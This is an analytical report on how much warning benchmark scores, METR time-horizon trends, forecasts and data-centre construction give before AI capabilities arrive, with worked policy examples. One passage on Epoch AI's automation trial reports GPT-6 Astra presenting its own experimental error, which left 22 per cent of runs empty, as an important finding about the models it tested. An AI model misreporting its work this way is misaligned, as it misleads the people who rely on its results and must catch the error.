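The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index launched in October 2025. The next leader reached 4.17 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent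 for Fable 5.2.

In Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, a model has to find the mistake in photographs of deliberately misassembled IKEA furniture. The best model scored 28 per cent in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80 per cent ten months later, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, launched in March 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The first scores were tiny. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent, four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. On 3 September, ARC Prize announced a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

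The fourth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, is a set of graduate-level science questions and dates from November 2023. In Epoch AI's list of dated scores, OpenAI's o1-mini reached 60 per cent in September 2024 and xAI's Grok 4 reached 87 per cent in July 2025, about 20 months after the benchmark was introduced. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25 per cent and set off the 10 per cent alarm.

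| Benchmark | Early score | Later high score | Notice from 10% alarm | Notice from 50% alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | About 4 months | None yet: no score had reached 50% |
| Furniture assembly | 28%, November 2025 | 80%, September 2026 | At most 10 months from the first score | Unknown; about 6 months if progress was steady |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, spring 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | At least 5 weeks | None |
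| GPQA Diamond | 35%, July 2023 | 87%, July 2025 | Meaningless | About 10 months |

On ARC-AGI-3, the 50 per cent alarm would have gone off on the same day as the near-perfect score. Scores change in jumps as new models come out, and a large jump can pass both an alarm and the level it was supposed to warn about. The 10 per cent alarm is therefore safer, but even that gave less than five months' warning on the Remote Labor Index.

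The furniture figures may overstate the warning time. According to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, Epoch AI published its results on 23 September 2026. If it tested the November 2025 model only in hindsight, the ability was growing before anyone had a score to watch. The 28 per cent would then give a trace date, and both alarms would have gone off on publication day, giving no warning.

Whether a few months is enough depends on how long the response takes. Suppose a government wants to amend the law to support freelancers who lose work to AI, and to do it before the best agent can complete two fifths of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The alarm comes four months before that point and an amendment takes about a year, so the net warning is about −8 months. The true closing date is probably later, because clients have to change how they buy work before many freelancers lose it,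 a kind of delay Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. A developer that could add a safeguard in nine days would have had time to spare on three of the four benchmarks, if the watcher had picked the right threshold.

These cases also can't show how often benchmark scores give false alarms, because scores rose a lot on all four benchmarks. To find out, somebody would have to count the benchmarks on which a score passed 10 per cent and then stalled. Some probably exist, since Akhtar and colleagues found several old benchmarks written by experts that were still unsaturated.

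There is no stable rule for how long benchmarks last. Epoch AI says they tend to saturate within one to three years, while a speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says most last months and the best last a year or two. If the second estimate is closer, someone relying on older benchmarks would expect too much warning.

### Can the slope itself give a warning?

A watcher could track how fast scores rise instead of waiting for them to cross a fixed threshold. This works if progress speeds up gradually. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, so the record continues after any single test saturates. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* reports that, in simulations with artificial data, the method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

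That is quick enough for a government to learn that its plans assume too slow a pace. It is rather slow as a warning about a particular ability, since Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 little more than a month before the near-perfect score. Real data are also messier than simulated data, partly because developers can tune models for popular tests.

Extrapolating from past benchmark scores can miss a sudden improvement, as it would have in robotics. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found no measurable progress on precision tasks from August 2025 to August 2026. In the next three months, the leading system's odds, a measure of its skill relative to other systems, rose 21-fold.

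The rise came largely from outside robotics, from the general language models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Language models now rank above every system designed specifically for controlling robots. Someone monitoring progress might have done better by following general models and testing them on robots at release. This is a fairly strong reason to run dangerous-ability tests on every new frontier model, even when the last five results were flat.

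### Why scores can understate what a model can do

A benchmark score measures a model together with the software around it, which researchers call a harness or scaffold. This software determines what the model can remember, which tools it has and how long it can work. If someone later gets much better results from the same model, the first testers under-elicited its ability, meaning they did not bring out all that it could do.

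OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, even though it had solved a long-standing mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the fix, which was to let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. In one of the games, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With the two settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

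GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at best with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserves its reasoning between steps. At medium reasoning effort, the scores were 38.6 and 98.4 per cent, so a tester with the standard harness would not have set off the 50 per cent alarm. The tester would also have paid about $48,000 instead of $19,000.

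Under-elicitation, or testing a model in a way that doesn't show its full ability, delays the warning a benchmark gives. It can also distort the trend in scores, because gains from better tools look like gains from a better model. The Remote Labor Index results from July 2026 used stronger scaffolding than earlier ones, so the rise from 4.17 to 15.8 per cent reflects both better tools and better models. This makes it harder to compare models fairly, but it matters much less for warning, since people who use a model also get the better tools.

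François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepts such settings if all users can get them, nobody developed them for the test, and testers report both the settings and the cost. That rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but tests meant to warn of misuse need a looser one, because an attacker can build tools for one purpose and doesn't need a fair comparison between models. Testers who care about misuse should report the best result they can get, and treat even that as a minimum.

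### Why scores can overstate what a model can do

Benchmark questions are usually tidy and easy to grade, but real work often isn't. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

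Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so that result does not mean these tasks are two thirds of the way to automation. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of runs produced nothing, and it presented this as an important finding about the models. A manager would have to catch that mistake, which takes much of the skill that automating the experiment was supposed to make unnecessary.

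*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered the next round, in November, and again found that no model met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on real work and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

High scores also mislead because models can answer inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated attempts and related versions.

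Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time and twenty in a row only 54 per cent of the time. The benchmark also exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong at least once. The results are therefore better for showing that a single-attempt score hides unreliability than for estimating how unreliable a model is in everyday use.

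### Which readings lead, and for what?

How reassuring a score of 10 per cent is depends on how much failures matter. An attacker who can try twenty times, with an independent 10 per cent chance each time, has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An AI system that has to complete twenty steps without a mistake needs a success rate far above 10 per cent at each step. Independence is a strong assumption, since a model may fail the same task every time, and 10 per cent on the Remote Labor Index means success on a tenth of the projects, not a one-in-ten chance on each. Even so, the alarm for misuse by people who can easily retry should be set at a lower score than the alarm for harm from a system that someone trusts to work alone.

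For misuse, the useful warning sign is the first score clearly above zero on a test of the specific dangerous ability, using the best tools available. It can come early enough for responses that take days or weeks, such as a developer's safeguards. It may also come early enough for software repairs that take a few months, if defenders start as soon as the score appears. It will usually come too late for new laws. A general measure of how fast scores are rising is better suited to decisions about pace, such as how often to repeat tests or whether to bring forward a review.

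Pass rates on real projects and consistency scores are more informative about worker displacement than single-attempt accuracy, because employers are likely to hand over a task when they no longer need to check every result. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow as models reach the full standard. A rise in the share of requirements met, from 65 to 82 per cent, can give warning of this when no results are acceptable yet, but it doesn't measure how hard the remaining requirements are.

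Saturation comes too late to warn of any harm that the first capable model can cause inside the company that developed it. It can still give useful warning of harms that require the ability to spread, including misuse of a later open-weight copy, if hospitals or software maintainers can act in the few months before that copy appears. Once a benchmark saturates, watchers also need a harder test, preferably one that is already running. ARC-AGI-3 went from launch to a near-perfect score in about six months, so a replacement that was started at launch and took a year to build would have left them without a usable test for about six months.

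## How far ahead do trend lines and forecasts see?

Models get close to the top score on most benchmarks too quickly for anyone to draw a long trend through the results. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, avoids part of this problem by measuring how long a task a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. This length is the model's time horizon, and it has no upper limit. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half its attempts at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

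If time horizons grow steadily, an official can estimate when models will gain an ability that none has yet. The estimate depends on how METR measures the horizon and on whether growth continues at the same rate.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' experience on average but no inside knowledge of the task. A two-hour task is therefore two hours' work for a new hire, and less for someone who already knows the code. METR sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, or to an expert's estimate where it has no reliable human time.

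Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. Solving for the task length at another success rate, p, gives:

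horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Setting h to 12 hours and β to 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and gives an 80 per cent horizon of only about 1.2 hours.

The 50 per cent success threshold is a convention. As with benchmark scores, a higher threshold is better for anticipating job losses, and a lower one is better for anticipating misuse by people who can retry. Retrying helps less than the curve implies, though, because a model may fail some tasks every time. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

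### From a doubling time to a date

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the longest time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

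If growth continues at the same rate, the time left before models reach a longer horizon is:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target / present)

Going from 27 hours to a target of one working month, about 167 hours, requires log₂(167 / 27), or about 2.63, doublings. These take 18.4 months at seven months per doubling and 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling, so the faster rate roughly halves the warning time.

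In between, in January 2026, METR had published estimates from a larger set of tasks, and these depend heavily on the year in which the trend starts:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time from 27 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 18 months |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 17 months |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 11 months |
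| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 8 months |
| November 2026, new tasks | About 3.6 months | 9½ months |

The doubling time has not fallen steadily, since November's figure is longer than the shortest from January. It also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new ones gave 131, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5.

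Suppose a government fears that criminals will use AI agents for month-long hacking campaigns, and wants to amend the law before public models can complete a month's software work half the time. The EU's recent amendment took about a year. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, an amendment that takes as long would have a net warning of about +6 months, but if it doubles every 3.6 months, the law would change about three months too late. A software repair campaign that takes three or four months would finish in time at either rate.

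### How errors in the level affect the date

If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, and the date when the trend reaches a given horizon shifts by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of that factor. METR could therefore write in 2025 that a tenfold error would change arrival dates by about two years. At the current pace, the shift would be one year. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also puts the shift at no more than about a year, even though it argues that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long.

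Faster growth shrinks the error, measured in months, but this is little comfort because it shrinks the warning time by the same proportion.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a handful of attempts or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

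A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. The horizon could therefore reach a working month in about 5 to 14 months, rather than in exactly 9½. An amendment that takes a year might be on time or seven months late, and nobody could tell which from the horizon alone.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might also change the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, they would have finished sooner than typical professionals. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is. METR could settle this by releasing data on who did which task.

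The longest tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. In the January set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more. A few tasks can therefore change a leading model's estimate a lot. METR put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours using all its tasks, and at just over seven using only those whose contents it had kept private. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the gap mostly reflects the model's strength at a few optimisation tasks.

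### Are all doublings equally hard?

The formula assumes that each doubling of task length is about as big a step for AI as the last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In METR's curve, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans need for a task. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and it better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

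The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. A fairly small improvement can raise a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Both are tenfold increases, so they look identical on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the long-run exponential growth. When they plotted each model's general ability instead of its time horizon, the result looked almost identical to METR's chart. But the tasks they analysed were no longer than about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that longer ones will follow the same line. Models could take much less time than the formula suggests to get from 27-hour to 167-hour tasks if difficulty barely rises over that range, or much more if it rises steeply.

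There is a plausible argument that, beyond a certain length, longer projects are not much harder for a model. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, points out in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence) that people can rarely split an hour of debugging between them but can usually split a month-long project. If most long projects are made up of shorter ones, a model that reliably handles two weeks of work might, with good record-keeping, handle a project of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

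The strongest evidence on the other side comes from figures OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI for research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with horizons estimated from benchmarks for the same models. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon grew at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would put real research about a year and a half behind the benchmark. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

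The ratios are less reliable than they look because Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's combined index, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. But METR's own tests support the same conclusion for work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

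So the trend line probably gives too early a date for the full automation of AI research, which needs a lot of judgement. It seems a better guide to hacking, because an attacker can usually check whether an intrusion worked, much as METR's software checks an answer.

### Why trend lines miss a change of pace

METR's first trend line started at one hour in March 2025 and doubled every seven months, which put the longest horizon at about 7 hours in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours, which the line would not have reached until about December 2027. If the old and new tasks are comparable, anyone who planned by the line had 13 fewer months than they expected.

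METR had given a wider range of one to four doublings a year. The outcome fell inside it, but the range was wide enough to include anything from about 3 to 100 hours. METR had also noticed that the trend for 2024 and 2025 alone would bring the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years. In March 2025, nobody could be sure whether that faster trend would last.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined the change of pace on four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's own index, a combination of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They checked how well each curve predicted later results, then added another data point and repeated the check. Their main test was accuracy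 over the following six months.

Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. On the other three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

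The initial jump reduces warning time only once, by a fixed number of months. The steeper slope is much more important to notice because it shortens every later warning.

The change in trend is also harder to notice. No one could have fitted the second line in the summer of 2024, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning models until September. Even afterwards, the two lines take time to separate. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, the new line takes about seven months to reach twice the old one. METR describes a factor of two as the typical uncertainty in a single model's horizon. Results from several models help only somewhat, because METR tests them all on the same tasks.

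People took longer to agree on the change than the two to three months that Epoch AI's simulations had suggested would be enough. In August 2025, almost a year after the first reasoning models, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons were doubling every 135 days. He added that the data were still consistent with a one-time bump from a single model, OpenAI's o3. METR's faster estimates followed in January 2026, and Epoch AI's study three months later.

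A trend line is therefore a reasonable guide until developers find a new way to improve models. The next change could also be a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a large share of developers' computing. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

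The acceleration may also cover fewer skills than the charts suggest. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Scores on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, kept rising at the old pace. The 3.6-month figure may not apply to risks such as persuasion or bad medical advice.

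### Have forecasters done better?

A forecaster can allow for things that a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. A month later, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the January forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

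November's 27 hours is much closer to the first forecast than the second. If public models stayed on the 3.6-month line, they would reach about 35 hours by 31 December, still within Cotra's original range. But METR changed its tasks in between. If the new ones are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, models would have scored higher on the old set, and the revised guess may have been better than it looks. The February measurement was still a weak reason for such a large revision, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

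Greenblatt (2025) had revised in the opposite direction. The subtitle of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called artificial general intelligence before 2029 "substantially less likely". Greenblatt recalled finding it plausible that models would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. Progress had been faster than the historical rate but slower than Greenblatt expected. Six months later, Opus 4.6 was well past eight hours.

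Greenblatt's own measurements were a better basis for a forecast than the disappointment was. Starting from GPT-5's level, a horizon that doubles every 135 days, the recent rate, would reach eight hours in early April 2026. At the long-run rate of 210 days per doubling, it would get there in late August. METR reported its 12-hour result on 20 February, so both dates were too late, the first by weeks and the second by about six months.

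Larger groups made bigger errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of these predictions with what happened. Benjamin Todd sat on the panel, and includes forecasts that turned out badly:

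| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80 per cent horizon, end of 2026 | Most expected 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the averages | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
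| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |

On the first question, a planner who trusted the panel would have had eight months less warning than expected. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and experts did somewhat better. The errors on mathematics were even larger. Todd attributes the slowest forecasts to two mistakes. Forecasters predicted a pace midway between the old trend and the faster one, and they treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as small, when it may take about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

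Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which is also what Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. A forecaster can underestimate how quickly models will improve and still be right about their economic effects.

Leaders of AI companies forecast capabilities best and were only a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months. They have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also profit from excitement about AI. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will also score well in any period when progress is rapid. The same acceleration lies behind most of the misses in the table, so they are perhaps closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

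*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts, so nobody can check whether events that forecasters call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. It also reports that one long-range forecast, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task, moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

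Even forecasters who expected fast progress have had to shorten their timelines. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that before 2029 there would be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. In November, after METR's study inside Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that everyone on the team now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. A government that made a two-year plan in August would have lost about a year of it by November.

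### Using the line to set an alarm

The RAND review recommends using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and setting triggers in advance for revising a plan. METR's trend can supply such a trigger. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at which a response has to start:

alarm level = target / 2^(response time / doubling time)

For a target horizon of 167 hours and a response that takes a year, the alarm level is about 51 hours if horizons double every seven months, and about 17 hours if they double every 3.6 months. Since nobody can be sure which pace will hold, a cautious government would start drafting the law at 17 hours and could leave the final vote until the horizon is higher. If growth slowed, the downside would be a draft that goes unused for a while.

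One trigger RAND suggests is AI being able to complete software projects that take several weeks. If that means 80 hours, AI would reach 167 hours less than four months later at the current pace. That is enough time to change assumptions or prepare a software repair campaign, but far too little for an amendment.

The lower alarm also works only if someone is measuring when the trend reaches it. The line with a 3.6-month doubling time, extended back from 27 hours, crosses 17 hours in early September 2026. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours, and it did not publish its update with longer tasks until 20 November. An official waiting for a reliable reading from METR would have started about eleven weeks late.

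## What do chips, data centres and training runs reveal in advance?

Companies have to pay for chips, power and buildings long before a model exists, and outsiders can see much of this investment. An official who cannot wait for METR's next measurement can track these inputs instead.

The steps towards a new model follow a rough order, but they overlap, and outsiders often learn of them out of sequence. A company tells investors what it plans to spend, orders chips, arranges electricity, clears land and puts up a building. Once the chips arrive, a training run starts and produces a model months later.

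### From cleared land to a released model

The data centre in Abilene, Texas, is one of the few that outsiders can link to a particular model. It is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

| Date | Stage at Abilene | Months before release |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 23 |
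| 18 July 2024 | The developer, Crusoe, announces a data centre | 21 |
| August 2024 | Crusoe applies to build a gas power plant | 20 |
| June 2025 | First racks of chips arrive | 10 |
| 26 September 2025 | First building is fully operational | 7 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 0 |

The construction dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which combines satellite images, official filings and company statements. The announcement is from Crusoe (2024), and the release date is from Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). For the public, 18 July is the better notice date, because few people check satellite images of a site before a data centre is announced there.

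Crusoe's power plant is harder to fit into the standard order. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as much as seven, so Crusoe decided to generate its own electricity. Texas approved the permit in six days. Someone watching only the grid connection queue could have missed the project.

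Early news about the chips at Stargate Abilene was also misleading. In 2025, Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* reported a plan to install those chips by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that by November 2026 the site had the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI chips. That is roughly six times what 64,000 GB200s would provide, if both sources count chips in the same way.

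The training run is the least visible stage. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had begun early training work at Abilene, according to RCR Wireless' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*. A satellite image could not have shown this, because a working data centre looks the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

Other sites have been built faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the first cluster of chips at a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI was running less than eight months after land clearing began. SpaceXAI built next to an existing building and installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. If a model followed the first cluster as quickly as GPT-5.5 followed Abilene's first building, land clearing would have given about 15 months' notice instead of 23. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race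 to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years, so the Memphis site was unusually quick.

The dates are approximate because Epoch AI assumes, unless it has better evidence, that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. Its estimates of cooling capacity, which it uses to help work out how many chips a site can hold, could be wrong by a factor of two. An error of a few weeks in the dates matters little when the notice is over a year.

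### How well have projections held?

Spending has been predictable. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown 70 per cent a year since GPT-4, and projected $770 billion for 2026 if the trend continued. Mantell and Stewart report that the companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, compared with a projected $155.1 billion.

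That is an error of less than one per cent, but it was an easy test, because Epoch AI made the quarterly projection in February, when the quarter was already under way. The full year is a better test. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the same companies without Oracle. Their combined guidance for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. The definitions differ slightly, but the trend line seems to have been more accurate than the companies' own January plans.

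Spending is easier to project than AI ability, partly because companies commit to it years ahead. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. By contrast, METR's first trend line for AI ability was 13 months behind actual progress after 20 months.

Construction schedules have been less reliable. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) expected to power up the first two buildings at Abilene by the middle of that year and finish all eight by mid-2026. The first two were fully operational in September and December 2025, and Epoch AI estimates November 2026 for the last two. According to Cleanview, problems with power and cooling equipment also took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. Delays like these are harmless to someone relying on the schedule for warning, because they give that person more time than expected.

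Public records also give a partial view of the next two years. At another Stargate site in Texas, building filings list completion dates as late as May 2028, and Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* warns that plans can still change after construction starts. For example, OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took it over.

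The list of future sites is probably also incomplete. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would rise from Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to about 6.5 million by January 2028, but the largest site Epoch AI has identified for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Either growth is about to slow, or someone will build a larger site that Epoch AI has not yet identified.

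### What must developers report, and when?

Legislators can make large training runs an official signal by requiring developers to report them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Article 52 of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold or it becomes known that it will.

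The second condition matters because a developer usually decides how large a run will be before starting it, so a strict reading would put the notice date before training or near its start. A notice sent only after the model has crossed the threshold would be much less useful. Running at 30 per cent of their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, the chips in Abilene's first building would perform 10^25 operations in about a day and a half. By the end of the two weeks, the same run would have reached 10^26.

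Some models may never be reported. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify before training ends, and it seems to exempt a model that a company keeps for its own research. The threshold may therefore give no warning of loss of control inside a developer.

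A fixed threshold also becomes less selective each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That run was fifty times the EU's threshold, so regulators can't tell much from a notification about how close a model is to the frontier. The Commission can designate models individually, but only if it already knows about them.

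### Why the inputs do not identify the ability

Axios reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it withheld access from software developers until it had finished extra cybersecurity safeguards. Nobody could have predicted that delay from the cleared land at Abilene. Even once a very large site exists, observers can't be sure who will use it. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, but Anthropic has been using it since June 2026.

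Total spending is an even less reliable guide to future capabilities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. These developers also need some of their share to serve existing customers, so a new data centre may lead to a more capable model or only shorten waiting times.

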